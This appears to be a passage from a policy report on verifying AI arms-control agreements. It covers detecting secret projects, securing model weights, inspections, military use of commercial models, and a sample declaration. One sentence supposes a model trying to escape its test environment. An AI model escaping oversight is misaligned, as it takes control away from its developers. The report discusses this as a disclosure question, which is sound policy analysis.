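| Whistleblowers | Existence, purpose and progress | Projects whose few insiders are loyal | Partly |
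| Interviews | Contradictions in the official account | Well-rehearsed lies | Rarely |
| Inspections | Chips and hidden rooms at a chosen site | What the chips are computing | No |
| Devices on or near the chips | Unreported work at a known site | Sites that nobody has declared | No |

States can agree not to obstruct monitoring that doesn't require their consent. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and other remote means, and forbade interference with them. Smaller countries would still depend on what the United States or China chose to share. An international agency might too, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

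The existence of a frontier-scale project is the easiest thing to discover. A rival with good satellites, chip estimates and spies would probably find a project that needed hundreds of thousands of chips, even without permission to enter the country. It would be much less sure of finding a project that used 10,000 chips, or one divided among 20 ordinary buildings. No method in the three studies could rule out secret research on a handful of chips.

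A site's purpose is much harder to establish from abroad, because satellite images, grid data and chip sales are nearly useless for this. A rival has to rely on informants and intercepted messages, and decide whether to believe them. Once the necessary equipment exists, inspectors could, with the host's consent, compare a site's reported work with what its chips did.

Progress is even harder to detect. Outsiders can estimate how large a model a country could train from the number of chips it has, but that estimate becomes less informative whenever researchers find a better method. Scher suggests testing other countries' models for improvements that those countries' reported work cannot explain. These tests work only on models outsiders can access, so a government that never released its best model could hide its progress from everyone except spies and any inspectors it let in.

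## Protecting model weights while keeping a program visible

A government can have an honest reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its best models, because anyone who gets close to a model might help to steal it. A thief only has to copy the file of weights, so the owner keeps the original and may never notice the theft.

### What a thief gets

A model's weights combine everything that went into it, including computing power, training data and the researchers' own improvements. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words. The thief would also need to know how the model's parts fit together, but could perhaps work that out from the weights. The stolen copy would run without the company's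 monitoring of what users ask.

A thief who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model. Harris and Harris (2025) note in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the victim could still get better results from the same model by giving it more computing power. This would put China at a real disadvantage, because it is short of chips. But the victim would immediately lose its lead in training, and a thief with discoveries of its own could pull ahead.

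### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and used their answers to define five levels of security. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins and a record of who opened what |
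| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defense |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone inside, and eight independent layers |

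At level 5, the owner may use only hardware and software that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights had to be limited to a few dozen people or fewer. Sella Nevo, the lead author, later told AI Frontiers that level 5 would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models. If so, most of an AI company could work much as it does now.

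Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in people's heads as well as on servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways a method could leak, including a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. If hardware limited all data leaving a building to 5 kilobits a second, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 51 years to get out, but a ten-page description of a training method would take less than a minute.

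### What has changed since 2024

Companies and officials have made more visible progress in writing standards than in meeting them. The fullest standard for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the frontier companies. It is designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. In July, the US government's standards agency, NIST, published a more general draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

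There is no public evidence that any company has reached level 5. In 2025 a former cyber-operative told Harris and Harris that existing AI clusters were "not even close to being close". Some obstacles are in the chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on another processor in the server for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack. The task force also doubts that a company can vet its staff well enough without the government.

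The draft's security measures would make a project harder to hide in one respect. The weights stay in a "weight enclave" within a single building, with only a narrow connection to the rest of the network. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites. A state that wanted the strongest protection might therefore be unable to split its project among 20 ordinary buildings.

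### Why a secured project looks like a secret military one

At the highest level of protection for training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to have government-style clearances, work only at approved sites and accept limits on travel. Some might have to live on site. The buildings would have shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Guards and a halt to publishing could already make a company look like a secret military project to analysts in Beijing. Georgy Flyorov inferred the American atomic bomb project after noticing that fission research had disappeared from journals. The resemblance would be much stronger if scientists also disappeared into a closed compound.

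American analysts already read Chinese security this way. Harris and Harris cite a report that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports as a sign that the Chinese government was making superintelligence a national priority. The government may have been doing so, but RAND's researchers recommend travel restrictions to any company that wants to keep its methods from a capable spy agency. A restriction that would seem prudent at an American company could therefore be taken as evidence of national mobilization at a Chinese one.

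Strong security also makes insiders less likely to reveal what a project is for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would divide the work into compartments, and at the top level nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive ones. If each insider again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the project in any year, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100 lowers the yearly chance of exposure from about 10 percent to 1 percent. Having fewer insiders protects well against spies, but it also weakens one of the few ways a rival could learn that a project is peaceful.

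False documents can also cause confusion. From level 4 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps", which plant misinformation to trace leaks. A foreign spy who stole a planted document might report a breakthrough that never happened.

### Gladstone AI's plan for a secured national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* is the most detailed public plan for securing a national effort. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers. They blacked out parts of the public version, mostly descriptions of weaknesses and methods of attack.

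They would put the project in new data centers far from cities, because security experts doubted that anyone could secure existing buildings well enough. Vetted contractors would staff the sites. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project. AI companies would do the work, and the government would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would pay for much of the project in return for a share of the profits from any models that were safe to sell.

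The plan is hard to reconcile with keeping the program visible. It calls for remote sites partly because local records and freedom of information requests might otherwise reveal sensitive details. Its first step is to delay China's progress, and the project would work from the start alongside teams that disrupt Chinese AI projects. A government that did this could not credibly tell China that the project was no threat.

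Harris and Harris argue that offensive operations are necessary because a defender who relies on protection alone will eventually lose. Every operator they interviewed agreed, but people who have spent their careers on such operations are likely to think them necessary. The argument is also much stronger for catching spies at home than for sabotaging data centers in China. Shielded buildings and careful vetting would protect the weights whether or not anyone attacked a Chinese laboratory, so a government could adopt those measures without the rest of the plan.

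No national security professional the two authors spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, because there was too little trust. The authors still suggest that the project help develop ways to enforce a treaty without trust, such as chips that report on their own use. They also think that if superintelligence looked impossible to control, better intelligence on Chinese progress could give the United States the option of not building it.

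### A project that could still change course

Hastings-Woodhouse makes that option one of the main priorities of a centralized project. Her design, published five months after Gladstone AI's report, would also isolate the data centers from outside networks. It differs by placing some of the project's work outside the secure core.

The most important example is a team that would develop ways to verify international limits on AI. Its members would not need access to the most powerful models, so they could have lighter security clearances and work with foreign researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests housing the team in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Sandia, which already researches verification. The United States could then show another government how it proposed to check compliance with an agreement without revealing anything about how to build AGI.

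A civilian-led board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or giving an existing one more authority. An inspector general would audit the work. If the project were a defense contract, existing law would require reports to Congress twice a year, and the public would see them within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security.

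Americans would learn more from these arrangements than foreigners would. A board that meets in secret would not reassure Beijing, and a redacted report would reassure it only a little. But a project with its own auditors and a verification team would at least have reliable facts to disclose and staff responsible for working out how to disclose them. Under Gladstone AI's plan, officials would have to create that capacity later, probably during a crisis.

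### What each disclosure gives away

Governments can disclose some facts about a program and withhold others, though they often treat it as either secret or open. Some facts can be very useful to a worried rival but of little help to someone trying to steal the model weights.

| Fact disclosed | What a thief gains | What a saboteur gains | What an anxious rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reason to start looking | The same | An end to guessing about whether there is a program |
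| Location | A place to recruit spies | A target, if satellites have not already found it | A site to watch for expansion |
| Size | A rough idea of what the models are worth | An estimate of how much damage an attack would do | An upper limit on what the site can train |
| Budget | Little from a total, but suppliers' names from a detailed list | Suppliers to tamper with, from a detailed list | Warning that the program is speeding up |
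| Purpose | Almost nothing | A motive, if the purpose is military | The fact it most wants to know, if it believes the answer |
| Safety results | Ways around safeguards, from the full results | Ways to make the model misbehave, from the full results | A sense of whether the builders can control their system |
| Capabilities | Advice on which model to steal, and when | A sense of how urgent an attack is | An estimate of how close the program is to AGI |
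| Training methods | A way to build similar models without stealing one | Places to corrupt the data or code | More than it needs, and help in catching up |
| Weights | The finished model | A copy to search for flaws | Full knowledge of the model, along with the model itself |

Disclosing a large program's existence, rough location and size adds little security risk, because the attackers that level 5 is meant to stop will learn these facts anyway. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century writer on codes, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. By the same reasoning, a data center is badly protected if its weights are safe only while its address is secret.

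A government can publish a program's total budget and withhold the details, as the United States has done with its national intelligence budget every year since 2007. Rivals could then notice a sudden doubling of spending without learning which company made the cooling pumps.

Projects also need to disclose some safety results and withhold others. A rival would learn a lot from knowing that a model had tried to escape its test environment and that the project had paused in response. It would not need the exact prompts that caused the behavior, which a saboteur could use as instructions. Disclosing such a warning may also benefit the country that gives it, since an AI system that escaped control in China, for example, would endanger Americans too.

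Disclosing capabilities is harder. Proof that something is possible helps imitators even if it doesn't show them how to do it, and a high test score can alarm a rival as easily as reassure it. Letting foreigners question the model freely would also risk letting them copy some of it. According to AI Frontiers, a developer can train a smaller model to mimic a larger one from its answers, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. It would be safer to let inspectors ask the model a limited set of questions at the host's site and take away only the scores.

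Training methods may deserve more protection than any single set of weights. A stolen model goes out of date within a year or two, but a better method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual ideas could make training ten times as efficient and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

### Managed access

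Arms control inspectors have long had to check facts at sites that hold secrets. Under managed access, the host lets them in but may cover equipment, turn off computer screens, remove papers and limit which rooms they see. If the host refuses to show them something, it has to try to address their concerns in another way. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens nuclear inspections, both include versions of managed access.

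New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how a country can open a program to inspection while protecting its secrets. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host covered the warheads first so that the inspectors couldn't see their design. If the host said that an object was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

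Much of this would carry over to data centers. Inspectors could count covered racks, open a few at random and check for hidden rooms without seeing a screen or touching a working server. A thorough visit is safest before the owner loads any weights, because there is no model in the building to steal.

Such a visit would confirm the site's existence, location and size, but not its purpose. Covering a warhead doesn't hide what it is for, but a covered rack of chips could be used to design medicines or plan a war. Monitoring equipment that could distinguish between these uses would have to handle the information the host most wants to protect. Placing foreign equipment next to the weights would also conflict with RAND's limits on who may supply the hardware.

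However, the needs of inspectors and security staff do overlap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes monitoring all the connections into and out of groups of AI chips and blocking every other route data could take. An automated system could then check a claim, such as that no unreported training job was running, and keep everything else confidential. The draft standard for level 5 also calls for a few narrow connections and shielded equipment, though its aim is to keep the weights in. A data center built to keep out spies might therefore be easier to monitor than an ordinary one. The MIRI proposal is based on three weeks of research, and two hostile governments would need to see the equipment tested before relying on it.

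Interviews are one of the better ways to learn a project's purpose, but they are harder to manage because a researcher who talks freely for ten minutes could reveal a valuable method. The host could insist on agreed questions or have a security officer in the room, but either would make the answers less candid. Inspectors might do better to interview people such as the managers who schedule the jobs, who know who uses the computers but not how the training works.

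Inspectors would also learn from visits where a site was vulnerable. Former special forces soldiers who toured an American data center with Harris and Harris quickly noticed ways to disable it, and a foreign government could send inspectors with the same training. The host can limit this risk by choosing the route, keeping inspectors away from critical equipment and fixing obvious weaknesses before the visit.

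### Visible sites as targets

Opponents of declaring data centers can argue that rivals could use a list of a government's AI sites to choose targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. The attacks damaged the structures and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

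The Gulf attacks provide little support for hiding such sites. Amazon advertises the countries it operates in but generally doesn't disclose exact addresses, and Iran still found the buildings. Brookings describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. That may have been an excuse, but it suggests a believable civilian purpose could protect a data center better than an unlisted address.

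Precise information helps an attacker. Satellites can photograph cooling towers and substations but cannot show which transformer has no spare or how long the backup generators would last. Harris and Harris heard from one former operator that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data center. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. A declaration could give a site's location and total power supply without revealing such weaknesses.

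Physical protection would help more than secrecy about the location. According to Harris and Harris, simple additions could block the cheapest form of the attack they describe, and a fuller fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. But Brookings warns that even expensive defenses may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. A country at war with a capable enemy should expect to lose some data centers, whether or not it has declared them.

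An owner that keeps copies of the weights elsewhere can lose a data center to an attack without losing the model. Harris and Harris point out that in a race the delay could still be decisive. Losing the site could also force the owner to continue in a less secure building, where the weights would be easier to steal. A country that was not racing could wait for repairs, so the same attack would do it much less harm, and a visible site would be less dangerous to own.

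A government can also give the list to its rivals without publishing it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Each side keeps the other's list confidential, so terrorists and other governments learn nothing from the exchange. Concealment can protect a facility, as Karl Mueller argues, but it protects a small or mobile one much better than a building that needs its own electrical substation.

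### Which secrets security needs

Secrecy is justified when a fact would help someone copy a model, get into a site or disable it. These facts include weights, training methods, encryption keys, unpublished flaws in the safeguards, the names of people with access, and the details of guards, suppliers and spare parts. A state could keep all of them secret and still be open about its program.

A state can protect the weights without hiding that a large program exists, roughly where it is, how much power it uses, what it costs in total, who runs it or what it is for. Capabilities and safety results are more sensitive than these facts but less sensitive than the weights, and a state could report them in summary, perhaps after a delay.

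A government may still want to hide these basic facts to surprise a rival, avoid questions at home or keep a military purpose quiet. But it could not honestly say it was doing so to prevent theft of the weights. If it gave that reason for classifying a program's existence or purpose, other countries would have good grounds to suspect a different one.

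## Whether civilian and military frontier AI can be told apart

A government that promised to keep its frontier AI civilian could mean that civilians run the work, that civilian money pays for it, that developers train the model for civilian purposes, or that only civilians use it. A warship is military by all four tests, but a leading AI model can be civilian by some and military by others, so a government could choose the test that suited it.

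### One model, four answers

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was civilian by one test, because civilians at a private company ran the work, but not by others. Most of Anthropic's money came from investors and commercial customers, but some came from the Pentagon, which signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. According to Biddle, each contract was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes meant to "improve military advantage", among other aims. Together the four contracts were worth up to $800 million, less than 0.25% of what four big technology companies invested in AI in 2025.

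Anthropic trained Claude to handle almost any task involving language or code, so its purpose was neither military nor civilian, and it had users of both kinds. In the Iran campaign, the US armed forces used Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting, which included Claude. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in that campaign. Scientific American describes a more modest role, in which Claude summarized information and could not fire weapons. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an adversary linked to Iran also used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

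| Test | Result for Claude in early 2026 | How a state could pass the test and still arm itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the work | Civilian | Let a company build the model, then buy access |
| Who pays | Almost entirely civilian | Pay as an ordinary customer once the model exists |
| What the builders train it for | Neither | Train a general model and adapt it later |
| Who uses it | Both | Keep the military users secret |

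Adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so outsiders who watch for large training runs would probably miss it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the final contract but withdrew the confirmation within hours, and the journalist could not establish what the military had ordered despite having the document.

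### What a developer can forbid

Anthropic tried to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A judge blocked that decision under one law in August, but an appeals court let a separate one stand in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

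These limits would matter little to the Chinese military. Neither limit stopped Claude from helping American officers choose targets, so the model would have remained a military tool even if the Pentagon had accepted both.

The dispute also led the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it kept using private companies' AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. Its press release, War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, adds that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. A senior official told Vincent that by September, people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. In October, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon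 has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

A company that wanted to withdraw its model in the middle of a war might not be able to. Tillipman cites reporting that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. She adds that a supplier's contract remedies usually come only months or years after the disputed use. Technical controls can take effect immediately, and OpenAI says it keeps control of access and monitoring, but the Pentagon told officials in its January strategy to seek models without such restrictions.

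### China's military-civil fusion

Under its official policy of military-civil fusion, China aims to move technology, staff and money in both directions between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new Communist Party commission to carry it out. China's 2017 AI plan applies the policy to AI.

Some American officials go too far in concluding from China's policy of military-civil fusion that any Chinese AI company is in effect part of the army. In a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found that the policy described what Beijing wanted more than what it had achieved, and that Chinese planners had partly modeled it on the American defense industry. Chinese leaders have used the phrase less in public since about 2022, which leaves foreigners unsure whether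 the policy has weakened or leaders just mention it less.

Chinese military developers do use commercial models. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous military vehicle that reportedly ran on DeepSeek's AI. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an American model that Meta lets anyone download. If models are classified by who uses them, Meta's civilian model had become a Chinese military one without Meta's consent.

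The United States and China differ most in what happens when a company refuses its government. Anthropic publicly refused, sued the US government and stayed in business. A Chinese developer would find that very hard, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Even so, Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the American armed forces, because the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. Chinese scholars follow the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies closely. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) examined the eight suppliers' agreements a month after the Pentagon announced them.

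If "civilian" meant that no army used the models, the United States and China would both break the promise as soon as they made it. If it meant only that companies ran the laboratories, both could keep the promise and still give their soldiers the best models available.

### Why inspection is so difficult

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Every arms control agreement has to let inspectors see enough to detect cheating, but the more they see, the more they can learn about how to attack or outcompete their hosts. The pair's earlier paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argues that two properties of the technology determine how severe this problem is.

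The harder it is to tell military technology from civilian technology, the more closely inspectors have to look. A missile silo looks like nothing in civilian life, so a satellite picture is enough to identify it. Fermenters like those of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons program, also have civilian uses, so inspectors have to go inside the plant to see what they are for.

Integration, the degree to which the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, determines what else inspectors see. Nuclear power plants need close inspection, but they are self-contained, so inspectors learn little about the host's armed forces or wider economy. This is partly why so many states have let the IAEA in.

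Military and civilian AI look nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the model to tell them apart. Companies, intelligence agencies and militaries use the same systems, so this access would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore be too intrusive for a government to accept.

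Better monitoring technology might help less than hoped. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a loop in which each improvement in monitoring creates a new reason to resist it. Suppose a state agrees to report when its chips are busy and nothing else. A rival with good analytical software could infer from those reports how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. The state then reports less, so the rival becomes less sure that the state is complying and asks for more. Daley wants systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, but considers it unproven that they could hold up against a determined government.

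Vaynman and Volpe are too sweeping when they write that the security risks of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits. Their argument is convincing for a model's purpose, which nobody can learn without close access to the model. It is much weaker for a project's existence and size, which outsiders can often establish from the street or from satellite images.

### Making military AI look different

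Vaynman and Volpe do not think AI itself can be controlled. They treat it as something militaries add to existing weapons, and expect it to make those weapons harder to recognize. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could pass for a cargo ship. An AI-guided fleet of farm drones might be ready for battle within hours.

However, governments can also create differences that the technology itself does not require. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, and launching satellites from above-ground pads on liquid-fueled rockets built to carry more weight. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although neither country did it to help inspectors.

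The proposed remedy is an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would do the same thing deliberately. Members would put a verifiable digital watermark in every military AI system, or run them on special chips and isolated networks. They would audit one another. Countries outside the group could buy advanced military AI only if they adopted the same markings, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

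Companies would join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could limit their purchases to members. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark identifies a military system only if its owner wants it identified. An army that wanted to hide a system would leave the watermark out, and inspectors would see one more unmarked system among millions. Vaynman and Volpe rely on audits to deal with this, but auditors would first have to know that the system was military, which the watermark was supposed to show. Marking works better for things that are already hard to hide, such as missiles or ships.

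The remedy also applies to finished weapons, whereas a pledge about frontier AI concerns the training of general models years earlier. The Pentagon's buying power currently discourages a separate military design, because the Pentagon pays for the newest commercial models and wants to be able to switch between suppliers. Its classified networks provide some of the isolation that a cartel would require, but they cover only the computers on which soldiers use a model and leave out those on which a company trains it.

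### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman use the same framework to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications" because it would need the very largest data centers. They also argue that it would not be integrated into the economy, since nobody can depend on a system that does not exist yet, and that states would accept losing some secrets to prevent something so dangerous.

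Size distinguishes a military AGI megaproject from a hospital's scheduling software, but not from the normal business of a frontier AI company. The largest AI data centers today belong to firms that sell chatbots and coding assistants, and several of those firms openly say they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it.

There may also be no clear boundary between useful AI and superintelligence. A company might sell a model that writes software, then one that runs experiments, then one that designs its own successor, with paying customers at every stage. Katzke and Futerman avoid this difficulty by assuming a sudden leap in capability. But such a leap could happen without any visible change in what the model's builders are doing, since the training run that produced it could look like a somewhat larger version of the previous one.

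The claim holds up better for the proposed treaty, which would forbid the project no matter who ran it, so inspectors would only need to measure the size of a training run. A pledge to stay civilian would let a company carry out the same run that it forbids an army, so inspectors would have to tell civilian runs from military ones, which they can't do by measuring size.

Their suggestion that states keep the clusters that train frontier models away from the computers that run military AI would still help. Inspectors could then visit the training clusters without learning much about the military computers, and military equipment at a training site would be a warning sign.

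Vaynman and Volpe think a cartel can last only if the first state to reach AGI gains no overwhelming advantage, because otherwise cheating would be too tempting. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to reach superintelligence does gain such an advantage, so a government that shared their assumption could not count on the cartel.

### What outsiders can check, and what a promise only to declare gives up

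Of the four meanings, who runs a laboratory is the easiest to check. Inspectors could look up its owners, interview its managers and notice military officers giving orders, but a state can set up a civilian front, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. Funding is harder to trace, because many of the American contract documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit are heavily redacted, and a Chinese court is unlikely to make the army release its own.

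Checking the purpose of a general model is close to hopeless, because it can serve almost any purpose. Checking how it is used is no easier. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complains that the Pentagon has not told Congress or the public how it uses AI tools. Chinese inspectors are unlikely to find out if even American senators do not know.

Outsiders therefore cannot check a broad pledge to keep development civilian, though they could partly check the narrower claim that the armed forces do not themselves run the country's largest training projects.

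A state could instead promise only to declare its frontier programs, without promising to keep them civilian. It could then announce a military AGI project and build it openly. Its rival would no longer have to guess whether such a project existed, but might learn that it did. In the earlier worked examples, a government that becomes sure its rival is racing should race too.

In return, the promise would be much easier to verify. Daley analyzes an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Inspectors would compare the declared runs with records of chip use and would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Daley calls this advance warning a weaker bargain than a limit on what AI can do, but still useful because it makes surprise less likely. The agreement would appeal only to governments that do not expect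 a small lead to become permanent. It would also not cover abilities that a model gains by reasoning for longer during use, which takes no new training run.

Governments have previously settled for banning only what they could verify. Early in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that summer left out underground tests. Both moved their testing underground and continued it for more than 25 years.

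## What a declaration would have to say

A government drafting a declaration could borrow from Marsh's proposal for verification at large data centers, Belfield's proposal for oversight of frontier training runs, and Daley's analysis of advance notice. The text below, which is only an illustration, combines these ideas with a promise about military control.

1. A frontier project is any work that trains or runs general-purpose AI models and exceeds the threshold in clause 2. A project is secret if State A has not reported it under clause 5.
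2. The threshold is 100 megawatts of power at one site, or chips equal to 100,000 H100s across all the sites a project uses. State A will review both numbers every year.
3. The declaration covers companies as well as government bodies, models that nobody has released, and work abroad that State A or its companies control.
4. State A has no secret frontier project and will not start, fund or direct one. Its armed forces and intelligence services will not direct any frontier project.
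5. Every March, a named agency will list each project above the threshold and its sites, with their location, power supply, number of chips, operator and main users. The head of government will sign the list.
6. The agency will give 60 days' notice before anyone starts training a model that will take more than 10^27 operations in total. It will say who is training the model and why.
7. State B may visit three sites a year of its own choosing, listed or not, at two weeks' notice.
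8. State A may withhold model weights, training methods and details of physical security. It may not withhold a project's existence, location, size or purpose.
9. The declaration takes effect when State B issues the same text. It lasts five years, and either state may leave after six months' written notice, during which it keeps reporting.

These are strong versions of the clauses. For each clause, the table gives a weak version, what an outsider could check, and how a state would most likely get around the strong version.

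| Clause | Weak version | What an outsider could check | Likeliest loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | "A program to build AGI" | That a large site exists, but not what it computes | Describing a general-purpose model as specialized software |
| 2. Threshold | "Significant" computing power, with no number | Roughly how much power a site uses | Staying just below the limit |
| 3. Who counts | Government laboratories only | Owners and customers named in company records | Renting chips through a foreign front company |
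| 4. Promise | "Has no plans" for a secret project | Very little without informants | Officers who steer a company without formally commanding it |
| 5. Reports | A statement that a program exists | The list, against satellite pictures and chip sales | Listing the right site with the wrong users |
| 6. Notice | A report after training ends | Little without monitoring equipment on site | Improving a model by letting it reason for longer, not by training it |
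| 7. Visits | Tours of sites the host picks | Chips and rooms at the site | Calling an unlisted site a command post and refusing entry |
| 8. Exceptions | Whatever the host considers vital to its security | Whether the report has gaps | Treating the names of users as a security detail |
| 9. Duration | "As long as circumstances allow" | Whether reports arrive on time | Preparing within the limits, then leaving |

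### Defining the program

The American and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on it, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on that term. But China's official list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A promise to forgo secret "super intelligence" projects could therefore mean different things to the two governments. Clause 1 avoids this problem by describing a project's size.

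Clause 4 covers the present as well as the future, so a state that already had a secret project would have to disclose it, lie or refuse to sign. A grace period of a few months would make disclosure easier. The wording "has no plans" is weak because any government could truthfully say it until it made plans.

The second sentence of clause 4 uses "civilian" in its narrowest sense, which concerns who runs the work. Both countries' armed forces already use commercial models, and this wording would let them continue.

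### Where to set the threshold

A drafter could set the threshold by purpose, spending, electric power or chips. Purpose is a poor choice because outsiders can't observe it. Spending is little better because a government could spread the $3 billion cost of 100,000 H100s, at $30,000 each, over several budgets.

Power is the easiest of the four to check, but a limit in megawatts would treat the two countries differently. 100 MW can run Huawei chips equivalent to about 48,000 H100s, or Google's newest chips equivalent to about 140,000. China would have to report projects a third the size of those the United States could leave unreported, and its negotiators would probably object. Adding a limit on chips, as clause 2 does, lowers the American figure to 100,000, which is still about twice the Chinese one.

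A fixed power limit also allows more computation over time as chips become more efficient. The table starts from the higher figure and assumes that the work chips do per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year.

| Year | H100-equivalents that fit under a 100 MW limit | Power limit needed to keep covering 140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 140,000 | 100 MW |
| 2027 | 224,000 | 63 MW |
| 2029 | 573,000 | 24 MW |
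| 2031 | 1,470,000 | 10 MW |

By 2031 a state could leave a project larger than today's biggest site off its list without breaking its word. Lowering the limit every year would prevent this, but analysts struggle to find data centers smaller than about 10 MW. If the limit fell below that size, it would cover the projects it was meant to cover, but nobody abroad could tell whether the state was respecting it.

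Governments could instead tie the threshold to the largest known site, for example at a tenth of its computing power, which is about 111,000 H100-equivalents today. The computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate the threshold would pass 1.1 million within two years. A moving threshold suits a government that fears being overtaken, because any project below it is well behind the leaders. It is much less useful to a government that fears a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the projects exempt from reporting keep getting more capable.

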